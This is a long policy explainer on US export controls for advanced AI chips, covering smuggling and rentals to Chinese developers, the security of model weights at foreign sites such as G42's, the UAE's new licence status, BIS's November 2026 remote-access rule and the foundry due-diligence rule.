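In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia's industry association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The company already offers customers a program, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country their chips are in, though smugglers are unlikely to use it voluntarily.

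The bill may turn out weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic inspections would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random because owners who know the date can prepare. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this.

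Congress seems likely to pass some version of the Chip Security Act soon. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act and that a vote was expected within days. Even a good location check only gives a warning. Someone still has to investigate, and by then the chips may be in China, where selling them is legal.

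### Renting chips to Chinese developers

A Chinese developer may be able to use Nvidia chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune. Their company had earlier rented the computers through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a local company instead, according to Tom's Hardware.

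Such rentals were generally legal at the time, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. The United States had limited Chinese remote access in the UAE through conditions in its export licences. Just Security points out that those limits ended in July 2026, when the UAE no longer needed the licences. A BIS rule of November 2026 restricts some rentals by Chinese companies and requires data centres to check who owns their customers.

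Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the data centre can cut off a customer once it discovers who the customer is, but it may discover this too late. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. If one GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, 1,000 GB300s could repeat that run in about 46 days. That is less than 3% of a site with 35,000 GB300s, so an operator watching only for customers who rent the whole site would miss it. Leading models now take far more computing to train, so the most important training runs are easier to notice.

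### How hard is it to steal a model?

Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its development and can remove its safeguards. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribery and break-ins. They defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Illustrative budget for the attack |
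|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals who try many targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND's researchers didn't think any company could reach level 5 at the time, and they expected that doing so would take years and require help from governments. Time reported in April 2025 that the consultancy Gladstone AI considered all of America's leading AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Gladstone relied partly on anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't check much of its case. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights but didn't claim that it would stop the most capable state attackers.

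Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because model weights are large compared with the text a model writes. At an illustrative four bytes per token, a site that writes a million tokens a second sends out about 32 megabits a second. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need more than nine months to copy one terabyte of weights. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the same theft would take less than 15 minutes.

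RAND also recommended keeping weights in as few places as possible. If each site had a 2% chance of a theft every year, for example, ten sites would have an 18% chance of at least one. The recommendation conflicts with the best protection against missiles, which is to keep spare copies and spare capacity elsewhere. A developer can resolve much of the conflict by keeping encrypted backups offline, but it can't serve users from an offline copy.

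### What does a foreign site add?

At home, the police help a developer protect its hardware, but at a foreign site they may be working with the thief. The host government can order a local company to open a locked room, and the company's employees may have no legal way to refuse. It can also recruit or pressure technicians whose families and residence permits depend on it. According to an article in Just Security, the US government has less information, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf now that it has lifted its export controls on chips for the UAE.

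Someone with physical access to the hardware can get around some protections that work well against remote hackers. A data transfer limit, for example, doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. Developers can encrypt a model's weights so that only an approved chip running approved software can read them, which is called confidential computing. But in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix broke several such systems by connecting equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest technician might have.

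The extra risk is hard to measure because sites in the United States aren't secure against leading spy agencies either. A Chinese spy might find it easier to hack a developer's offices in California than to get into a guarded building in Abu Dhabi. A foreign site adds the most risk if the host itself wants the model or is willing to ignore a theft. A developer can limit its losses by running only older or smaller models there, though customers in the host country will want the newest.

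### G42's safeguards and Chinese suppliers

G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, before American officials pressed it to choose between the US and China. It cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), and began to remove their hardware. Its sale of Chinese investments was less clear-cut, because the fund that managed them reportedly went to another company linked to G42's chairman.

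When Microsoft invested in G42 the next year, G42 also agreed to screen its customers and remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than rely on UAE courts. Microsoft also described a "vault within a vault", a separate area for chips and weights that few people could access. These measures are sensible, but a financial penalty paid years later wouldn't recover stolen chips or weights.

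G42 told Semafor that its data centres contain only Western hardware and that it keeps their computers separate from the cameras and cooling systems, which hackers might use to break in. It screens workers, customers and visitors, and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work there. It also monitors computing use for signs that a customer is building a dangerously capable model. G42 cited FIPS 140-2, an American encryption standard, but laboratories test encryption modules against it, not whole buildings, so it is little evidence about guards or staff.

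G42's interest in secure systems began partly with fear of the United States. A 2018 US law lets American investigators demand data from American technology companies even when it is stored abroad, and the UAE saw this as a threat to its control of its own data. A system designed to keep out American investigators may not be easy for American officials to inspect.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Satellite images show construction, and trade records show some imports, but neither shows who uses the chips. In 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip purchases by G42 and Humain on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. G42 can now buy more chips without such conditions. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give US officials more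 authority over it. Until that happens, outsiders largely have to trust G42, Microsoft and the two governments, all of which want the partnership to succeed.

### Could the host seize the chips?

At Stargate UAE, the host might not need to seize anything, because G42 will probably own the chips. It could stop serving OpenAI and give the computing power to someone else. At a site where an American company owns the chips, the host government would have to take them openly, but it would still control the land, the power supply and the roads.

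The host country could also threaten to switch the site off. If G42 rented out 350,000 GB300s at $2.31 an hour each, roughly a hyperscaler's hourly cost of owning one, a one-gigawatt shutdown would cost G42 about $19 million a day. OpenAI would lose less than 4% of the 26 gigawatts of hardware it had announced by October 2025, or almost a fifth if it filled the whole 5-gigawatt campus. The threat becomes serious only if a developer puts much of its computing in one country or has no spare chips.

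After a seizure, the supplier's power over the host depends on what the host still needs from it. Seized chips keep working, though some will fail, and the host already has the software to run them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate equal to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those faults were temporary, but even if all had been permanent, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years without replacements. Large operators nonetheless want spare parts, and the Commerce Department has let Nvidia send some to Megaspeed despite Nvidia's sales ban.

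Russia's seizure of foreign aircraft supports this estimate. After Western countries imposed sanctions in 2022, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 leased planes worth about $10 billion. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts, yet the airlines kept most of the planes flying by taking parts from other aircraft and buying through intermediaries. Chips have no moving parts, so a seized data centre should be easier to keep running than a fleet of planes. But chips lose value faster than planes, which aren't obsolete after five years.

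A supplier has more power if it can disable the equipment remotely. CNN reported that Russian soldiers took about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealer in 2022, and that someone locked the machines remotely before the soldiers could use them. Nvidia says its chips have no such switch and opposes adding one, partly because a hacker might learn to use it. Foreign customers would also hesitate to buy chips that Washington could turn off. An AI developer can get some of this protection by keeping the encryption keys for its models outside the host country. A host that seized the chips would not get the developer's models, though it could still run models that anyone can download.

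Friendly governments also seize companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China could respond so effectively because it controlled a later stage of production that nobody could quickly replace. The United States has similar leverage over a country that needs new AI chips every year.

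Compensation usually arrives too late to help. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips' oil projects in 2007, but an arbitration panel did not award the company its $8.7 billion until 2019. A GB300 would be obsolete after 12 years. Insurance can pay sooner, but the owners of the planes in Russia had to sue their insurers and did not win in London until 2025.

In normal times, the UAE would lose far more from seizing the chips than it could gain. The chips in a full one-gigawatt site would cost about $12 billion at $35,000 each. In response to a seizure, the United States could stop chip sales to the UAE, which hoped to import 500,000 a year, worth $17.5 billion at the same price. It could also freeze MGX's shares, including its stake in Anthropic, which has a paper gain of about $20 billion. A government that was fighting for survival or had already broken with Washington would care less about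 these losses.

Delivering chips in small batches makes a seizure less tempting, because the host would always lose more future chips than it kept. The 35,000-chip approvals of 2025 worked this way, whether or not officials intended them to. Since July 2026, G42 has been free to buy millions of chips, so the number it could keep in a dispute can grow much faster. Washington can reverse the rule that allows this, but that would affect only the chips G42 has not yet received.

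## Who may receive or rent advanced chips abroad?

As of early December 2026, most companies in countries closely allied with the United States can buy advanced AI chips without applying for a US licence. A company in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia usually needs a licence. A company with its headquarters in China needs one wherever it takes delivery, and since 19 November a foreign data centre has needed one to rent more than a few hundred chips to Chinese companies. In the UAE, the government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones can import chips without applying, but everyone else still has to apply.

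### How does BIS decide?

US export rules can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it uses American software and machines, and the United States claims control over products made that way. A seller shipping from Taiwan to Riyadh therefore has to check whether it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The seller first identifies the product's export control class. BIS puts advanced AI chips in class 3A090 and the computers that contain them in 4A090. The class depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length.

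Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the strictest part of the class. BIS also controls some slower chips that have high performance for their area, because a buyer could combine many of them.

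TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has about three-quarters more memory and reads it faster, so it runs large language models considerably better.

The seller then looks up the destination. BIS puts countries into groups, and a country can be in several at once.

| Group | Who is in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Closest partners, with the most exceptions to licensing | Britain, Japan, the UAE since July 2026 |
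| A:6 | Partners with fewer exceptions | Israel, Singapore |
| D:1 | Countries that raise national security concerns | Laos |
| D:4 | Countries that raise concerns about missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia |

Exporting advanced chips to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so exports there normally don't need one.

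A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence even for a data centre in London. Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, require a licence almost anywhere.

When a sale needs a licence, BIS shares the application with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and, in principle, reaches the president within 90 days. BIS also publishes a review policy for each kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", it will refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good argument. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application without a default answer, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

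### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and legally sold the resulting chip, the H800, to China, where DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones based on total processing performance (TPP), which slower connections don't reduce. BIS also began to require licences for exports to the Gulf states and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

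In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the main exceptions: buyers in 18 allied countries could receive chips freely, small quantities could go anywhere except embargoed countries, and approved companies could build data centres abroad under a single authorisation.

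Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 GB300s. Approved data centre companies could have brought in more.

Chip companies and several allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before Trump met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the rule stayed in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear which parts still applied.

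Without quotas, the administration could bargain with one country at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia 35,000 GB300 chips each, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary quota would have allowed either country as a whole.

### Chips for China, and for Chinese companies elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China itself. The law firm Baker McKenzie names Nvidia's H200 as an example. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, so it excludes the GB300.

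An exporter has to certify that American customers will still have enough chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer needs procedures for checking its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment, also reports a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China of 50% of the sales of the same chip in the United States. The tariff applies because the chips have to enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

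The relaxed policy doesn't extend to buyers outside China that have a Chinese parent company, for whom the Federal Register text keeps a presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s for Shanghai with some hope of success, while BIS would normally refuse it the same chips for Singapore. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because American officials can inspect a site in Singapore far more easily than one in Shanghai.

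Some exporters seem to have been unsure whether they still needed a licence for such subsidiaries. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. The requirement dated from 2023, so it remained in force even though BIS had stopped enforcing the later Diffusion Rule. The guidance gave BIS no new powers, but it made it much harder for sellers to claim that they had misunderstood the requirement.

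### The UAE's new status

In May 2026, G42 received its first chips under the November 2025 licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 14 July but in force from 10 July, moved the country from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 to group A:5.

Moving to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips throughout the country. BIS kept it for the UAE and then exempted particular buyers:

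- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that the rule mostly widens access to conditional exceptions, although the press described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free. An Emirati start-up that isn't on the list still needs a licence for a single GB300, and so does Anthropic, even though MGX owns part of it.

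G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by then, and if they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves, and moving the headquarters would change much less than changing the owners.

The deadline gives Washington a way to hold G42 to its promises, but G42 has nearly nine months before then to import as many chips as it can get. The shortage will probably limit its imports more than the rule does.

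Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in the decision. BIS expected the whole change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the effect.

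### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

BIS gave commercial reasons as well as citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes shares and bonds as well as businesses that Emiratis own. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that a BIS export control officer is stationed in the country.

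These reasons explain why the United States wants to reward the UAE, but they are weaker evidence that chips will be safe there. A country can be a loyal military partner and still have companies that re-export goods, and BIS described the UAE as a global logistics hub that smugglers might try to use. One officer, or even a small team, can't regularly inspect data centres holding hundreds of thousands of chips.

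Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* welcomed the change, arguing that Washington now treats Emirati computing as part of its own AI strategy rather than as a risk to manage deal by deal. Critics object to losing that deal-by-deal control. A licence lets BIS set conditions on security, customers and reporting, and refuse the next batch if the buyer breaks them. With a blanket exemption, BIS has to notice a problem and then amend a published rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected instead to MGX's links with the Trump family.

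The exemption for American companies is easier to defend because Microsoft and Google already run huge data centres full of the same chips and would lose far more than G42 would if BIS punished them. If BIS had exempted only the eight American companies, it would have sped up most of the planned construction and kept its control over G42.

Other governments now have grounds to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, so Humain needs a licence for every purchase beyond its 35,000 chips. Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, and it has also promised large investments in the United States, so it can make most of the UAE's arguments. Israel needs less help with chips, but it fought Iran alongside the United States and is still in A:6, below the UAE, which means fewer exceptions for other sensitive goods. If Washington refuses these countries,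 it will have to explain why the UAE is different, but agreeing would mean giving up its main means of setting conditions on data centres across the region.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Before November 2026, a data centre could legally rent a Chinese company chips that no one could legally sell to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS decided that providing computing power over a network isn't an export because the machine stays where it is. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, when few people expected rented computers to become strategically important.

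Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, renting chips is still not an export. But anyone who ships chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Under export law, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

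The control also applies to chips that arrived long ago. If a data centre in Johor imported its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. A controlled chip remains controlled when it is put into a foreign-made server.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean simply AI, because a 2026 presidential order directed agencies to use that term. Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are the accelerators described above.

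Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A disputed application can take BIS 90 days, so an operator would need to apply on the first day to be sure of an answer in time. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals open to challenge, which matters to operators who relied on the old opinions and could now face questions about what they did before November.

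The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has led trade talks with China, and BIS will review licences for rentals case by case, so the licences could become something to bargain over.

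### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The limit is 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H100s,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so 757 chips are within the limit and the 758th exceeds it. With GB300s, the limit is about 200 chips, fewer than three racks. They would cost about $7 million at $35,000 each and take up about 0.6% of a site with 35,000 of them.

The gap between the two figures is larger than the difference in the chips' usefulness. A GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s at the 8-bit arithmetic often used for training, but it counts as nearly four because of its 4-bit speed. The limit will become stricter with each new generation of chips unless BIS raises it.

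A Chinese developer that stays just below the limit could still repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months on 757 H100s, or in nearly eight months on 200 GB300s. But leading models now take far more computing, so the limit would make it hard for a Chinese competitor to keep up using rented chips alone.

A company might try to get round the limit by renting a little from many sites. BIS partly addressed this by counting "linked" data centres together. These are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system, so an operator can't split a Chinese customer's chips between two linked sites and count each separately. A cautious operator would also add up the use of all its Chinese customers, because the limit is an aggregate.

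A customer could rent 190 GB300s from each of ten unconnected companies without any of them exceeding the limit. These separate sites would be poorly suited to training a large model but well suited to running one, since each site can answer different users. The rule therefore restricts training much more than everyday use.

Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what online shoppers and social media users see. BIS considers these harmless. But large Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance both run recommender systems and develop language models, often on the same kinds of chips. An operator can read a customer's contract and monitor its chip use, but may find it hard to tell when the customer switches between the two.

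The control doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. A Chinese company could in theory rent GB300s in Virginia under looser rules than in Malaysia. American authorities can at least investigate an American site directly.

### Does the rental rule apply in the UAE?

The November rule appears to restore some of the limits on Chinese remote access that lapsed in the UAE in July. BIS put the rental control in part 744 of its regulations, which covers dangerous uses and users, and applied it to data centres "wherever located". Under the July rule, the UAE's approved companies still have to follow part 744. So although G42 can import a million chips without a licence, it seems to need one before it lets Chinese companies use more than about 200 GB300s.

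The new control is weaker than the old limits, though. Under the earlier licences, BIS could forbid Chinese customers entirely and demand regular reports. Now G42 can serve them without permission below the limit and can apply for permission to exceed it. G42 has its own policy of screening customers, and it has a lot to lose if it breaks the rule. But BIS will have fewer routine ways of detecting a violation, since G42 no longer has to apply for each batch of chips and describe its plans.

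### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exports to these countries did not need one before. BIS chose them because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Malaysia and Singapore feature in several of the best-known smuggling cases, but the public evidence of diversion through Brazil is much weaker.

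Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Google can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence it may not get. The exemption makes sense if local companies are the most likely to pass chips on. It also shifts business to American cloud companies, and Malaysia may conclude that this was part of the purpose.

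Smugglers have moved between countries before and can move to a sixth, but the commerce secretary can quickly add countries to the list. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export system. Malaysia has a stronger reason to inspect its data centres if its access to chips depends on the results. However, a government that expects punishment may be less willing to tell Washington about the smuggling it finds.

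The table shows how the rules treat different buyers as of early December 2026, assuming that none of them is on a US blacklist.

| Buyer or user | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| British company in Britain | No licence |
| G42 in the UAE | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | No licence |
| Emirati start-up in the UAE | Licence |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Licence |
| Google in Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter must report |
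| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence |
| Chinese company buying H200s for China | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Chinese company buying H200s for Singapore | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Foreign data centre renting Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence, with case-by-case review |

### Bills in Congress

BIS can change any of these rules without a vote, and it has reversed itself so often that some members of Congress want to write parts of the policy into law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. The act would give BIS explicit power over remote access, so the agency would no longer have to treat a change of customer as a transfer of chips. It could also let BIS control rentals inside the United States.

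The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, as it can already do with large arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American customers first. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the final bill left it out. BIS now has a weaker version of this requirement for H200 sales to China, which need a certificate that American supply is sufficient. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, is closest to becoming law.

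### Should the United States spread its chips or hold them back?

People who favour looser rules argue that countries will build AI data centres with or without American help. If these countries use Nvidia's chips, their engineers learn Nvidia's software, their money pays for Nvidia's research, and the US government can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. If the United States refuses to supply them, Huawei gets the orders. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule partly for this reason.

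Their opponents argue that computing power is the main thing Chinese AI developers lack, so the United States should not help them get it. They add that in a shortage, every chip sold abroad is one fewer for American developers. This second argument is weaker for the UAE, because most of the 500,000 chips a year that the country hoped for would go to American companies. All 500,000 would use about 1.4 gigawatts, or roughly 7% of the world's current annual supply of advanced chips, and the fifth going to G42 would be less than 2%.

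The effect of a chip sale abroad depends on who uses the chips. If OpenAI or an Emirati hospital uses them in Abu Dhabi, the United States gains a customer and gives little to a competitor, but if a leading Chinese developer uses them, the same sale speeds up the development of models that compete with American ones. There is therefore a good case for spreading American technology to most countries but a poor one for spreading it to China, and the November rule broadly follows that distinction.

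If Washington wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology while keeping some control over them, it would make renting chips easier than buying them, which the policy on H200s doesn't do. A data centre can cut off a Chinese tenant within minutes, but a chip sold to Shanghai can't be recovered. Supporters of the present rules can reply that the H200 is an old chip, while a tenant in Malaysia could be using GB300s. BIS could meet that concern by allowing larger rentals of H200s and keeping the strict limit for newer chips.

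A tighter limit on rentals could also increase smuggling. Some Chinese developers who lose legal access to chips in Malaysia will pay more for them on the grey market, where the United States has even less control. But smugglers would struggle to replace the large, well-connected cluster that a developer needs to train a leading model. BIS will get a first indication of the effect after 17 February 2027, when it can compare the licence applications it has received with what it knows about Chinese tenants.

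## How do export rules reach chip designers and foundries, and how has China responded?

US export rules also apply when a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips tries to have its own made at TSMC or Samsung. A foundry must presume that any advanced processor it makes is a controlled data-centre chip unless a trusted company attests that it isn't. Since November 2026, designers in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and many other countries have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Chinese designers have largely lost access to foreign foundries, and the Chinese government is paying for a domestic chip supply chain.

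### Why does American law apply to a chip made in Taiwan?

The US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American software and machines under the foreign direct product rule. The rule could apply, for example, if a company in Singapore designed an AI chip with Synopsys software and TSMC made it in Tainan using machines from the American manufacturer Applied Materials.

Whether the foreign direct product rule covers a chip depends on how the chip was made, what it is and, in some versions, who will receive it. The production condition is met if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. One essential American machine can therefore be enough to meet this condition. For advanced AI chips the rule applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept that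 scope in November 2026. A chip that falls under the rule doesn't automatically need a licence, because that still depends on the country groups and the buyer's parent company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In 2022 BIS extended the rule to AI chips for China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the rule to keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese fabs.

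TSMC complies partly because BIS could cut it off from American machines, parts and software. A fab that used none of these would be outside the rule, but no advanced fab is known to do so. Even SMIC, China's leading foundry, relies on American machines it has already installed. BIS can therefore treat chips as products of American technology even when a Chinese foundry makes them for a Chinese company. This helps explain why BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Penalties could include fines and prison.

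### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had believed it was making the design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company linked to the bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025, the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for American goods.

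Gregory Allen, a policy analyst in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that US officials believed TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the figure at nearly 3 million. Huawei's 910C accelerator combines two of them and can do about four-fifths as much arithmetic as an H100. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the pairs survived packaging, 2–3 million processors would make 750,000 to 1.1 million accelerators, equal to about 600,000–900,000 H100s. By misleading its foundry, one customer may therefore have brought China roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling.

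Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A fine of that size would be a small part of TSMC's income but far more than the profit on the order.

### The foundry rule

Starting in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule, explains why this wasn't enough. Some controlled chips have fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer could also order bare processors just under the limit and have another company package them into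 something much more powerful. The foundry might not be able to tell, because its contract could forbid it to study the customer's design, and estimating performance from a design file is difficult.

The rule therefore relies on things that a foundry or packaging firm can measure. It works as follows:

1. The foundry checks the process. The rule covers processors made at the 16/14nm generation or below, or with transistors that aren't flat, which includes practically every advanced process.
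2. If the chip is covered, the foundry and the packaging firm must presume that it belongs to the strictest class of AI chip and is meant for data centres.
3. They can overcome the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorised".
4. They can also overcome it if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
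5. A packaging firm on a US list of approved companies can give the same assurance.
6. If none of these applies, they must treat the chip as a controlled accelerator and get a licence wherever one would need it.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the number that its process can fit in a square millimetre. For example, at 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres, and an accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres would have about 80 billion. The count covers everything in the finished package, so a designer can't stay under the limit by splitting a large processor into smaller chips and packaging them together.

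The strictest class treats chips more leniently if they aren't designed or marketed for data centres, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The presumption removes this advantage, which a customer could otherwise try to get just by describing an accelerator as something else.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, MediaTek, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. Most of the companies with large custom-chip programmes therefore did not need to apply for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but OpenAI's design partner, Broadcom, was, which may be another practical reason to use a design partner.

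Other companies can apply to join, including start-ups that have never made a chip but have credible plans. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an embargoed country can't apply. A committee of several US agencies considers each applicant's ownership, export control record, other business relationships and the controls in its home country.

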